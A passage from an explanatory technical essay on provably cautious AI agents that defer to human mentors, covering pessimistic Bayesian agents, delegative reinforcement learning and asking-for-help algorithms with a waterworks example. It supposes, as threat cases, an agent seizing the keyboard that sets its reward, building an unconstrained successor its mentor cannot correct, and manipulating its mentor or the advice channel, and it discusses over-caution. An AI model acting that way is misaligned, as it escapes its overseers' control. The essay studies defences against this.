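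The first condition, the random comparison, makes the agent defer to the mentor when the mentor might get more reward, whether or not there is any danger. Pessimism protects against danger, with the second condition covering cases in which the agent has no acceptable action of its own.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, any shortfall of the pessimistic policy's value below the mentor's tends to zero over time, as does the probability that the agent defers to the mentor. The pessimistic policy may also end up better than the mentor's.

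The proof starts from the fact that when a Bayesian agent gives the true model positive prior weight, every other model either comes to agree with the true model about the observations the agent will receive or loses all its weight. Every model in the credible set therefore eventually predicts the results of the agent's own behaviour correctly.

Suppose the mentor's policy kept looking better by some fixed margin. The agent would then keep deferring with a probability that does not shrink to zero, and would keep observing the results of the mentor's actions. The credible models would become accurate about the first step of the mentor's policy, then about the first two steps, and so on. Once they accurately predicted a better result from copying the mentor, the pessimistic value of copying would rise and the agent would do it. Any remaining advantage would lie further and further in the future,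 where discounting shrinks it toward zero, so the margin could not stay fixed.

The credible models need not agree about actions that neither the agent nor the mentor tries, such as 9 bar. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current situation, which may be a *trap*, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value. An agent in a trap matches the mentor trivially, because the mentor could do no better from there, so proving safety requires a separate theorem.

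### The precedent theorem

An *event* E is a set of histories that each end with an action, and E happens when the actual history enters that set. "Someone sets the pumps above 8 bar" is an event. Cohen and Hutter call their safety result the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. For an event E that the model class can express, the following holds with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

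for the whole lifetime of the agent: if E has never happened before, the agent will not take an action that makes it happen. Only an action chosen by the mentor can bring about the first occurrence. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world model, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a hypothetical world model, μ_E, that makes the same predictions as the true model μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. The list already contains μ_E, because it includes every world model up to some level of computational complexity and μ_E is only slightly more complex than μ.

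1. The constant c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by the prior weight of μ. Until E happens, both models give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves this ratio unchanged. If c_E is 0.001, the doomed copy has a thousandth of the truth's weight after one day and also after ten years.
2. The true model is unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. If the data come from μ, then 1/w(μ | data) behaves like a player's fortune in a fair game, because its expected next value equals its current value. A fair game multiplies a player's fortune by 20 at some point with probability at most 1/20, so the truth's weight ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value with probability at most 5%. The general result is Doob's martingale inequality.
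3. If the weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, the credible set must contain it, because all the other models together weigh less than β.
4. A policy whose next action triggers E has value 0 under μ_E, so its worst case is also 0. If any other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the pessimistic value is 0 and the agent defers.

The fixed ratio between models made the posterior average unreliable at 9 bar, but here it protects the town. No amount of ordinary operation can rule out the hypothesis that disaster follows the first time anyone exceeds 8 bar, so the agent leaves the decision to exceed 8 bar to the mentor.

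The designers need a mentor who avoids dangerous events, and an upper limit on how hard those events are to recognise. They do not need to know which events are dangerous, since each event has its own doomed copy. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, signed michaelcohen (2020), Cohen gives the example of the event that everyone is probably about to be dead. Nobody can define this event formally, but designers may be able to guess how much computation a definition would need.

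The theorem's probability is over the histories that the true world could produce, not over the agent's beliefs. The guarantee also holds for many events at once, which is necessary when a planner chooses the actions. As long as the weight on the true world model does not fall too low, the agent respects the precedent for every event whose constant is at least c_E.

Cohen and Hutter also conclude that if the model class can express the event "the agent takes an action the mentor would never take", the probability that this event ever happens tends to zero as β approaches 1. They further conclude that the agent has no reason to cause an unprecedented event as a means to something else, because the doomed copy predicts no reward afterwards.

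### The price in β

If w(μ) = 0.01, c_E = 0.001 and the allowed probability of failure is 5%, the bound requires (1 − β)/(0.001 × 0.01) ≤ 0.05, so 1 − β can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. The agent therefore has to consider enough world models to cover 99.99995% of its posterior. The steps of the proof lead to the same number. With 95% probability, the truth's weight always stays above a twentieth of 0.01, which is 0.0005, so the doomed copy's weight stays above a thousandth of that, which is 5 × 10⁻⁷.

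Cohen and Hutter consider the factor w(μ) less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could choose the first N actions, and the posterior after them could serve as the agent's new prior. If the true model's weight has risen to 0.90 by then, 1 − β can be 90 times larger.

The mentor-led period can raise the true model's weight, but it does not change c_E unless E happens during it. The weight can rise only so far, because models that agree with the true model about everything the mentor does keep their weight relative to it. If the mild and severe models start with equal priors and the mentor never exceeds 5 bar, neither one's weight can rise above 0.50.

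The constant c_E depends on how complicated the event E is. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit of program length, as in Bengio's proposal. If recognising E adds K bits to the program for the true world, c_E is about 2^(−K). A value of 0.001 corresponds to about 10 bits, which is less than the space needed to store two letters of plain text. The table shows the largest 1 − β that keeps the failure probability at or below 5%, for events that take 10 and 100 bits to recognise.

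| Truth's weight at the start | Event of 10 bits | Event of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 0.90 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻³² |

The program for the true world may already contain much of what is needed to recognise E, which would reduce the number of extra bits. Still, ten bits seem unlikely to be enough to identify a catastrophe.

At such levels of β, the main worry is over-caution. The credible set contains doomed copies for every sufficiently simple event that has not yet happened, and most of those events are harmless. The arrival of step one million is one example. If its doomed copy is still in the credible set when that step arrives, every action has a worst case of 0 and the mentor has to take over for that step.

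A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting. In his post, michaelcohen wrote that he did not know how useful the agent would be at a β high enough to inspire confidence in its safety, and that it might never become much better than a human. In a comment on the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that any method that ignores what people value could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

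Cohen and Hutter argue informally that their agent would be useful. They suggest, with some hesitation, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have seen. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit such patterns. But the theorem requires a β of 0.9999995 even for a ten-bit event, and people probably overlook far fewer patterns with that level of certainty.

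A lower β than the theorem requires might be enough against some dangers. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent with two explanations of its reward. The reward depends either on how satisfied the human operators are or on which numbers someone types on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed the second explanation might try to seize the keyboard. If both explanations are in the credible set, the first limits the worst-case value of seizing the keyboard, because a takeover would leave the operators dissatisfied. This requires only that the first explanation has substantial weight, and the forum post suggests that a much lower β would be enough for that. Cohen and Hutter present the argument only as motivation, and add that reassuring arguments should be held to a higher standard of rigour than worrying ones.

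### Events the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers an event E only if the model class contains its doomed copy, μ_E. Cohen and Hutter define the class by limits on running time and memory. A program for μ_E must simulate the true world and also check at every step whether E has happened. If the simulation may take f(t) operations by step t, each check can use only about f(t)/t of them. If the class contains every world model computable in polynomial time, the theorem therefore covers every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time. Enlarging the class extends the theorem to events that are harder to recognise, but it also spreads the prior over more models.

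The definition of an event creates a subtler gap, because the history can enter E only through an action. Suppose E is "the record shows a burst main" and the agent sets the pumps to 9 bar. This action does not complete E, because the record does not yet show a burst. Under the doomed copy, the action loses value in proportion to the probability of a burst, but its value does not drop to 0. If the main does burst, any next action would complete E, so the agent defers, and the mentor's action formally counts as the first occurrence. The theorem therefore holds even though the agent's pump setting led to the burst.

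One can instead define the event as "taking an action that will eventually cause a burst with probability at least p". This event happens immediately, so the theorem can apply to it. But the michaelcohen post points out that it may be harder to compute than the burst itself, because recognising it requires predicting the action's consequences. At the waterworks, the simple event "above 8 bar" is enough. The difficulty matters for harms that have no simple sign at the moment of action.

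A coin-flip example shows how far the agent can depart from its mentor while still satisfying the theorem. The agent and mentor can choose heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 3/4 on average. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from the mentor as β approaches 1. They prove that, for every β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

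This is because the agent has to match the mentor's value of 3/4 from every late point in the history, including points where it is about to choose tails. Alternating tails and heads from such a point falls short, because the better reward always comes second and discounting reduces it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the alternating sequence is worth about 0.737. The agent therefore has to follow each tails with a surplus of heads fairly soon.

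Let E be the event that an outside observer, comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one, becomes 99% certain that the coin is biased. E would have only a small probability if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent it has probability 1. For a large enough β, the precedent theorem also applies to E, so the agent probably does not take the action that completes it. Since E still happens, the mentor must, with high probability, make the flip that completes it. The agent's extra heads bring the observer close to the 99% threshold, and an ordinary flip by the mentor then takes the observer past it. This is harmless here, and even welcome, because heads gives more reward. But the example shows that the mentor must be trusted to avoid catastrophe from any situation in which the agent may hand over control, not only when acting alone.

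The protection is also limited to first occurrences. If the mentor tries 9 bar and rewards continue, this refutes the doomed copy for "above 8 bar", even though a single success may have been luck. Without such refutations, the agent could not learn anything from its mentor. Some caution remains, because the severe model can still be in the credible set. If the mild and severe models start with equal weights and each day at 9 bar is an independent trial, the severe model's weight falls below 5 × 10⁻⁷ after ten uneventful days. The event "above 8 bar for the second time" also has its own doomed copy, so an agent with a β well above what the first occurrence required will wait for several demonstrations.

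### Approximating the agent

Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent's policy to within a chosen error. It lists every possible future up to a planning horizon and works backwards through them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, the algorithm must evaluate about 10⁴¹⁴ futures to choose a single action. Cohen and Hutter say that tractable approximations may preserve the results in practice, and that any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning will help.

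Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), addresses one part of this problem. It describes a new kernel for Gaussian processes with which computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of data points, instead of with the cube of that number. Quantifying uncertainty then takes less computation, but the kernel's assumptions about regions without data still have to be correct.

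*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, describes replacing the search for the worst credible model with a trained adversary that learns a world model from the agent's data. This model must fit the data almost as well as the best available one, and within that limit the adversary tries to make the agent's rewards as low as possible. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model. Allowing a worse fit corresponds to a higher β. For instance, if lying has always led to minimal reward in the training data, the adversary can choose a model in which every lie leads to minimal reward, even one that no human would detect.

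The post claims that novel actions stop being a problem because the agent can try them in the adversary's world during training, which seems too optimistic. The proof of the precedent theorem relies on the doomed copy being in the credible set, whereas a trained adversary considers only the low-reward worlds it finds. If it misses one, a capable planner may find a novel action that still looks good. The post argues for its claim but reports no experiment testing it.

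The post suggests reducing over-caution by making the agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about the rest. Far-fetched hypotheses, such as that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays, would then no longer stop it from acting. But this loses some of the original appeal, because someone now has to specify which dangers matter.

### A successor with simpler pessimism

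Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit, while the precedent theorem covers the agent's whole life. They explain that general environments contain traps, so no agent can have a guaranteed bound on its losses relative to the best possible policy. Comparing the agent with its mentor instead makes such a bound possible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for agents that ask for help and transfer knowledge between similar states. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al.) drops the reward and bounds the probability of harm for an agent that only imitates.

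*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents the direct successor to the 2020 agent. The new agent maximises the posterior average and has no credible set. Its pessimism comes from the range of rewards it considers possible. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of its world models predict a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It yields to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or less.

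An average can protect against unlikely models here because the imagined loss is so large. If models with a combined weight of s predict −L from now on, the value of the agent's best policy is at most 1 − (L + 1)s. With s = 0.001, an L of 1,999 lowers this bound to −1.

Ebtekar and Cohen use a prior over all computable environments, in which every world model has doomed copies. The doomed models for an event therefore have a fixed minimum share of the total posterior, whichever model is true. They prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor does. Here K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. The bound no longer includes the factor w(μ), and the guarantee no longer has a probability of failure. The safety proof does not use the true world model, so this part of the result does not need realizability.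 The required L still grows quickly with complexity, doubling with each extra bit in the description of E.

At each step t, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that grows slowly with t. As a result, the number of steps among the first T at which the agent falls short of its best mentor by a given margin grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3).

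The theorem's constants are discouraging. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors following the theorem's schedule still take about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth. With L = 1,999, w(μ) = 0.01 and a single mentor, the bound on the agent's accumulated squared shortfall becomes informative only after about 10²⁴ steps. The agent may do much better than its bound, and Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments on whether one can tune the trade-off between safety and performance for real tasks.

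Their agent is not computable, and it rejects both harmful and harmless novelty. It may also be unable to achieve results that require superhuman performance, since no mentor can achieve them. The guarantee depends on mentors never causing the bad event, even when they inherit a situation that another policy created, as in the coin-flip example. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor may be unable to correct because taking control of the original agent would not stop the successor.

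## Learning when to ask for help: Kosoy, and Plaut and co-authors

The guarantees for the pessimistic agents compare each agent with its mentor, because no learner can be guaranteed to match the best possible policy in a world with traps. For example, an agent might have two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and have observed nothing that indicates which is which. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

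Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a trap, a state that gives no reward from then on. In the other, the actions are swapped. If the agent takes a first with probability p, it falls into the trap on that step with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of the worlds, however long it runs.

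Most theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, avoids the problem by assumption. The usual measure of success is *regret*, the reward that a reference policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. Some results assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, or that someone returns it to the start at regular intervals. Others compare the agent with a policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent in Hell accumulates no regret after its first step. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

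If mistakes are permanent, the agent needs information that does not come from its own trials. In Kosoy's approach, the agent gets this information from a human mentor, because people's knowledge of danger is often partly intuitive and hard to specify formally.

### Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy's agent acts in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. At each step it either chooses an action itself or defers to the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, and observes what the mentor does. The agent has N hypotheses with equal prior weights. Each hypothesis gives the transition probabilities and the probability that the mentor takes each action in each state. One of the hypotheses must be correct about both the world and the mentor.

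In every state, the mentor must never take an action that loses value in the long run, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some number ε.

1. At the start of each interval of τ steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior weight, and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, the agent checks all hypotheses still on its list. If the mentor would never take this action in this state under one of them, the agent defers.
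3. After each step, the agent updates the weights and permanently discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a cut-off η.

The hypotheses that remain after step 3 are the agent's credible set. If the agent discards the sampled hypothesis partway through an interval, it takes any action that passes the check in step 2, or defers if no action passes.

Suppose the waterworks agent has two hypotheses with equal weights. Under the mild one, 9 bar is harmless and the operator chooses it on one day in ten. Under the severe one, 9 bar destroys the main and the operator never chooses it. When the agent samples the mild hypothesis, it wants to set 9 bar, but it defers to the operator because of the severe hypothesis. If the operator then sets 9 bar, this refutes the severe hypothesis, and the agent may set 9 bar itself from then on. If the operator declines 44 times in a row, the weight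 of the mild hypothesis falls below 0.01, and an agent with η = 0.01 discards it and stays at 5 bar.

Watching the operator for a few weeks can distinguish the two pipe models, which years of gauge readings at 5 bar could not do. The method uses the mentor's behaviour to answer a question that otherwise only a dangerous experiment could answer. That behaviour is informative because the conditions on the mentor exclude an operator who never uses 9 bar although it is safe and better, and one who sometimes uses it although it is fatal.

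Kosoy scales regret to lie between 0 and 1 and proves that its average over the N hypotheses is at most

C × [ ηN + t/τ + √((1 − γ)τ ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)τ ln N / η²)(1/ε + A) ]

where γ is the discount factor, A is the number of actions, t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and C is an unspecified constant. The term ηN covers the chance that the agent discards the truth. The term t/τ is the cost of leaving each interval in a worse position than necessary, and it shrinks if the intervals are longer. The square root covers reward lost by following a wrong hypothesis until the rewards expose it. The last term comes from deferrals.

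The agent defers only if hypotheses with substantial weight disagree about what the mentor might do, so watching the mentor reduces its uncertainty, on average by at least an amount proportional to ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty over N hypotheses is ln N, so the expected number of deferrals is at most about ln N/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 2,300, ignoring the constant.

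If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and τ grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms of the regret bound shrink at the same rate. The agent effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so making this horizon 16 times longer halves the bound. The resulting guarantee for each single hypothesis is

regret < C × [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + A)(t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, t = 1 and C = 1, this bound falls to 0.1 only for a horizon of about 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps. An agent might do far better than the bound, but ten hypotheses is also very few. The designer has to fix η and τ in advance for a particular discount factor. In *New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Kosoy was affiliated, acknowledges that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, while Kosoy thinks they already capture some of the essential features of the problem.

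### Why rare questions are not enough

Kosoy's agent can eventually ask about every state because there are finitely many, but real situations rarely repeat exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore studies an agent that faces a new input at each of T steps and has no list of world models.

The payoff of an action in their model is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. Regret is this probability for the mentor minus the same probability for the agent. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

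For these answers to be useful in new situations, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. This means that using the mentor's action for an earlier input x′ on the current input x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 0.1, using advice from a case at distance 0.2 raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

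Plaut and colleagues prove that, with this assumption alone, an agent that asks for help at a rate tending to zero has worst-case expected regret that tends to 1 as T grows. In some environments, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe but the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a payoff that dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle of the section and returns to 1 at its edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, knowing which action is perfectly safe in one section doesn't help determine which is perfectly safe in the next.

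With a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries on average only a 0.000025 chance of catastrophe, but together the wrong guesses reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 0.00001. The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong every time would survive with a probability of about 0.78, because each mistake would add too little risk.

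The agent in this example fails by making a very large number of small extrapolations. Each one looks harmless, and no single input is very far from the data.

### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

The construction needs a mentor whose correct action can switch independently in ever more sections. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The usual measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign every possible combination of actions. For example, take the class of policies "add a pump when demand exceeds c", with one policy for each c. At any single level of demand, some of these policies add a pump and others do not. But none of them adds a pump at one level of demand but not at a higher one, so the VC dimension is 1.

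With a finite VC dimension, the inputs must also be *smooth*, meaning that no group of inputs may come up more than 1/σ times as often as under some fixed baseline distribution. If σ is 0.01, situations with a baseline probability of one in a million can have a probability of at most one in 10,000. A planner that can steer the plant into one specific, unusual situation may violate this condition. The alternative is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs can force on the best learner. The guarantee then holds for any sequence of inputs, but the class of policies must be more restricted. Even the pump policies have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can keep forcing mistakes by picking a demand in the middle of the range still in doubt.

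The algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard learning method that gives weights to candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. To keep learning, it occasionally asks the mentor questions at random. The second part checks each action that Hedge proposes by looking for the nearest past case in which the mentor chose that action. If that case is too far away, the agent asks the mentor before acting.

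If the mentor has never taken an action, the agent has no past case to compare it with, so it always asks. The guarantee for a proposal like 9 bar therefore does not depend on predicting what the pipes will do. But if the operator once chose 9 bar, the agent may choose it without asking in situations that look similar.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the regret from each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps in one dimension allow at most 100 mistakes with a regret of 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.01. In ten dimensions the limit is about two mistakes, but each can add up to 0.27. The distance check has to allow larger distances in ten dimensions because covering the space with small neighbourhoods would take a very large number of questions.

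The agent does not need to know L, but anyone relying on the guarantee does, because the regret bound is proportional to L. A pipe that bursts suddenly would break this assumption, just as it would break LoSBO's limit on steepness. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine, where a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would normally carry similar risks. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a better encoding of the images would place the two spots far apart. That is true, but only someone who already knew about the jump could choose such an encoding with confidence.

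### The number of questions

In n dimensions, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is slower than T. The share of steps with a question therefore tends to zero, but extremely slowly when n is large. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues improve the rate to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) with a slightly different learning method. The table shows both for a million steps, again without constants and logarithms.

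| Dimensions | Questions, 2024 method | Regret, 2024 method | Questions, later method | Regret, later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 0.14 | 178,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

Under the later method, the agent asks for help less often, but its regret is somewhat higher. In ten dimensions at this scale, the agent asks on more than half of all steps under either method, and the bound still permits a large extra risk of catastrophe. To ask on only a tenth of the steps, the agent would need 10⁴² steps under the 2024 rate and 10²² under the later one. Including the omitted factors would make these results worse, since one of them is the diameter of the observed inputs raised to the power n.

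These are worst-case figures for an agent that starts with no data. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could remove the need to ask questions across the whole space. They also say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Reward under irreversible dynamics

A waterworks has to supply water as well as avoid catastrophe. The later paper extends the guarantee to reward in Markov decision processes where the agent may be unable to return to an earlier state and nobody resets it. Regret is now the difference in reward between two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every later step.

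The result needs no change to the algorithm. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. The safety guarantee therefore holds for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization. One can choose payoffs that represent transition probabilities, so that low regret keeps the agent's distribution of states close to the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent is in. The total is at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe regret. For a million steps in one dimension, this gives an average loss of about 0.03 per step, with the same omissions as before.

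Earlier guarantees of this kind, including Kosoy's, required a finite number of states, and the regret grew with that number. The new result allows infinitely many states but guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent approaches optimal reward even if the mentor rarely picks the optimal action.

### Disagreement or distance

Kosoy's agent asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, while Plaut and colleagues' agent asks when a case is far from past ones. The pessimistic agent instead compared values to decide when to ask, and an agent that imitates its mentor can defer when its models of the mentor disagree. Three situations at the waterworks show how asking based on disagreement differs from asking based on distance.

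On the coldest day on record, the planner proposes the usual 5 bar. Under the distance rule, it asks for help because the temperature is new. Under the disagreement rule, it proceeds without asking if temperature makes no difference under any of the hypotheses. This saves a question if the hypotheses are right, but may burst a frozen main if they are wrong.

When the planner first proposes 9 bar, both rules trigger a request for help, although the disagreement rule does so only if the severe hypothesis is on the list with enough weight. Finally, suppose a valve fails just above 5.05 bar, the operator once used 5 bar, and the planner now proposes 5.1 bar on a day like many others. If the action settings are coarse enough to treat 5 and 5.1 bar as the same action, the distance rule does not trigger a request. The disagreement rule triggers one only if someone included the valve failure among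 the hypotheses.

Asking for help when hypotheses disagree fails if a hypothesis is missing. Asking when an input is far from familiar ones avoids the difficulty of computing a posterior, but it fails if the measure of similarity overlooks something important. Plaut and colleagues also concede that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

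In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right, then tested it with the coin elsewhere. The agent had learned to run to the right and ignored the coin. It could ask for help from a mentor, a second network trained on the new levels. Across 1,000 levels, every rule tested for when to ask did better than never asking.

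But the rules based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action mostly made it ask for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Rules based on Deep SVDD, a neural network trained to map familiar inputs into a small ball and flag those that land outside, worked better, especially when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image. Asking at random moments did about as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than the uncertainty rules.

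To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further rules directly on the test levels, which a real application could not do. The rule given the game's image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The rule given only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin visible (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and relied on ledges instead. Running right had always been enough, so the agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin. A misplaced coin therefore did not register as new in the features the rule used to judge novelty.

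Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, repeated the comparison in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They evaluated more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to hand over control, and penalized the agent for using the mentor's time. No method came first in more than 3 environments. Asking at random with a tuned probability was again among the strong methods, and simple confidence scores beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

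Plaut is a co-author of both studies, but neither tests the theorems directly. Low confidence in an action differs from disagreement among world models, and Deep SVDD offers no guarantee about distance. The scores also measure average reward, which favours random asking more than a safety test would. A rule that asks on a random 10% of steps lets the agent take 90% of fatal actions unsupervised. The results still cast doubt on any guarantee that assumes reliable detection of unfamiliar cases, because the detectors often failed even in small games.

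### Mistaken, slow or overwhelmed mentors

Kosoy's conditions rule out a mentor who makes fatal mistakes, even very rarely. Suppose the operator sets 9 bar by accident once in a billion days. The agent defers only when a hypothesis gives the operator exactly zero probability of choosing a pressure, so the true hypothesis doesn't make it defer at 9 bar. An agent that samples the mild hypothesis can then choose that pressure immediately, turning the operator's tiny risk into a large one. Replacing zero with a small threshold would presumably help, but someone would have to choose a threshold that separates accidents from rare good decisions.

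Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect mentor and bound only the risk that the agent adds to the mentor's. If the mentor would survive a run with probability 0.95 and the regret is 0.01, the agent survives with probability 0.94. However, they model the mentor as a fixed rule that always gives the same answer in the same situation. A tired operator who makes one mistake does not fit this model, and the agent may later apply the wrong answer to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and they suggest that if there is no such person, it may be better not to build the application.

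Slow answers are a problem even when the mentor is perfect. In all of these models, the world pauses until the answer arrives. At ten seconds per answer, 534,000 questions would take about 185 eight-hour working days. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of safety-related handovers by their agent is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)), where −L is the agent's worst imagined reward. With L = 1,999, γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.01, the bound is about 920,000 steps, not counting those on which the mentor takes over for exploration.

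In *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, Kosoy considers a catastrophe that is already developing and could strike at any moment. Every delay loses long-run value, so a mentor could meet the original conditions only by already responding in the best possible way. Kosoy therefore divides states into safe and dangerous ones and relaxes the conditions in the dangerous ones, where the mentor may lose some value. The regret bound then depends on how fast the mentor loses value and how long the best policy needs to end the danger. The agent can now stop a catastrophe that its mentor could not have stopped alone, but the mentor must still be reliable once the danger is over.

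Plans beyond human understanding raise a harder problem. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor by combining steps. If a plan has 20 steps and the mentor takes each correct step with probability 0.1, the mentor completes it once in 10²⁰ attempts, while the agent can learn to complete it every time. But this mentor, too, must act safely even in states that only the agent's plan would reach. For example, an operator who runs a waterworks safely may not know what to do in the control room of a nuclear reactor that an AI has half built.

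One proposed remedy is a diary in which the mentor records the reasons for each decision. Since the diary is part of the environment, an agent that learns from the mentor would have to keep it too. A sensible mentor would not continue with a reactor without an explanation of how it works, so the agent would have to provide that explanation before starting one. This could make handovers safer when a person can understand the plan once it is explained. It does not help much if the mentor cannot tell a correct explanation from a merely convincing one.

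A planner might also influence the mentor or interfere with the channel that carries the advice. MIRI reports that, under certain assumptions, Kosoy's approach prevents such tampering and protects the agent from harmful changes to itself. The method treats a state with a corrupted mentor or reward signal as a trap, which the agent avoids because an uncorrupted mentor would never go there. This works only if the hypotheses identify the corrupted states correctly. Gradual persuasion is hard to fit into this scheme because there may be no single step at which the mentor stops being trustworthy.

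Ebtekar and Cohen require somewhat less judgment from the mentor, who needs to know one safe action, which may be to shut the agent down, but does not have to recognise every dangerous one. For tasks that exceed human ability, they suggest more powerful mentors that could be formally verified as safe. A proof of safety would need a trusted description of the world in which the mentor acts, but the agent asks a mentor because it lacks such a description.

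## Imitating a trusted person: why averaging over models fails

A mentor's time is expensive, so developers often replace the mentor with a model that predicts what the mentor would do. A planner may then pursue reward as long as its behaviour stays close to the prediction. For example, developers of language models commonly train a model to predict human text, which gives a *base policy*, and then use reinforcement learning to raise a reward while penalising departures from it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations as of 2026 measure the departure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

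### The KL penalty

For a proposed policy π and a base policy β, the divergence is

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / β(a) )

where the sum includes every action a, and natural logarithms give a result in *nats*. Say the base policy for the pumps chooses 5 bar with probability 0.99 and 9 bar with probability 0.01. A planner that tosses a fair coin between the two has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. One that always chooses 9 bar has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats. If the base policy never chose 9 bar, any planner that sometimes did would have an infinite divergence, and no finite budget would allow it.

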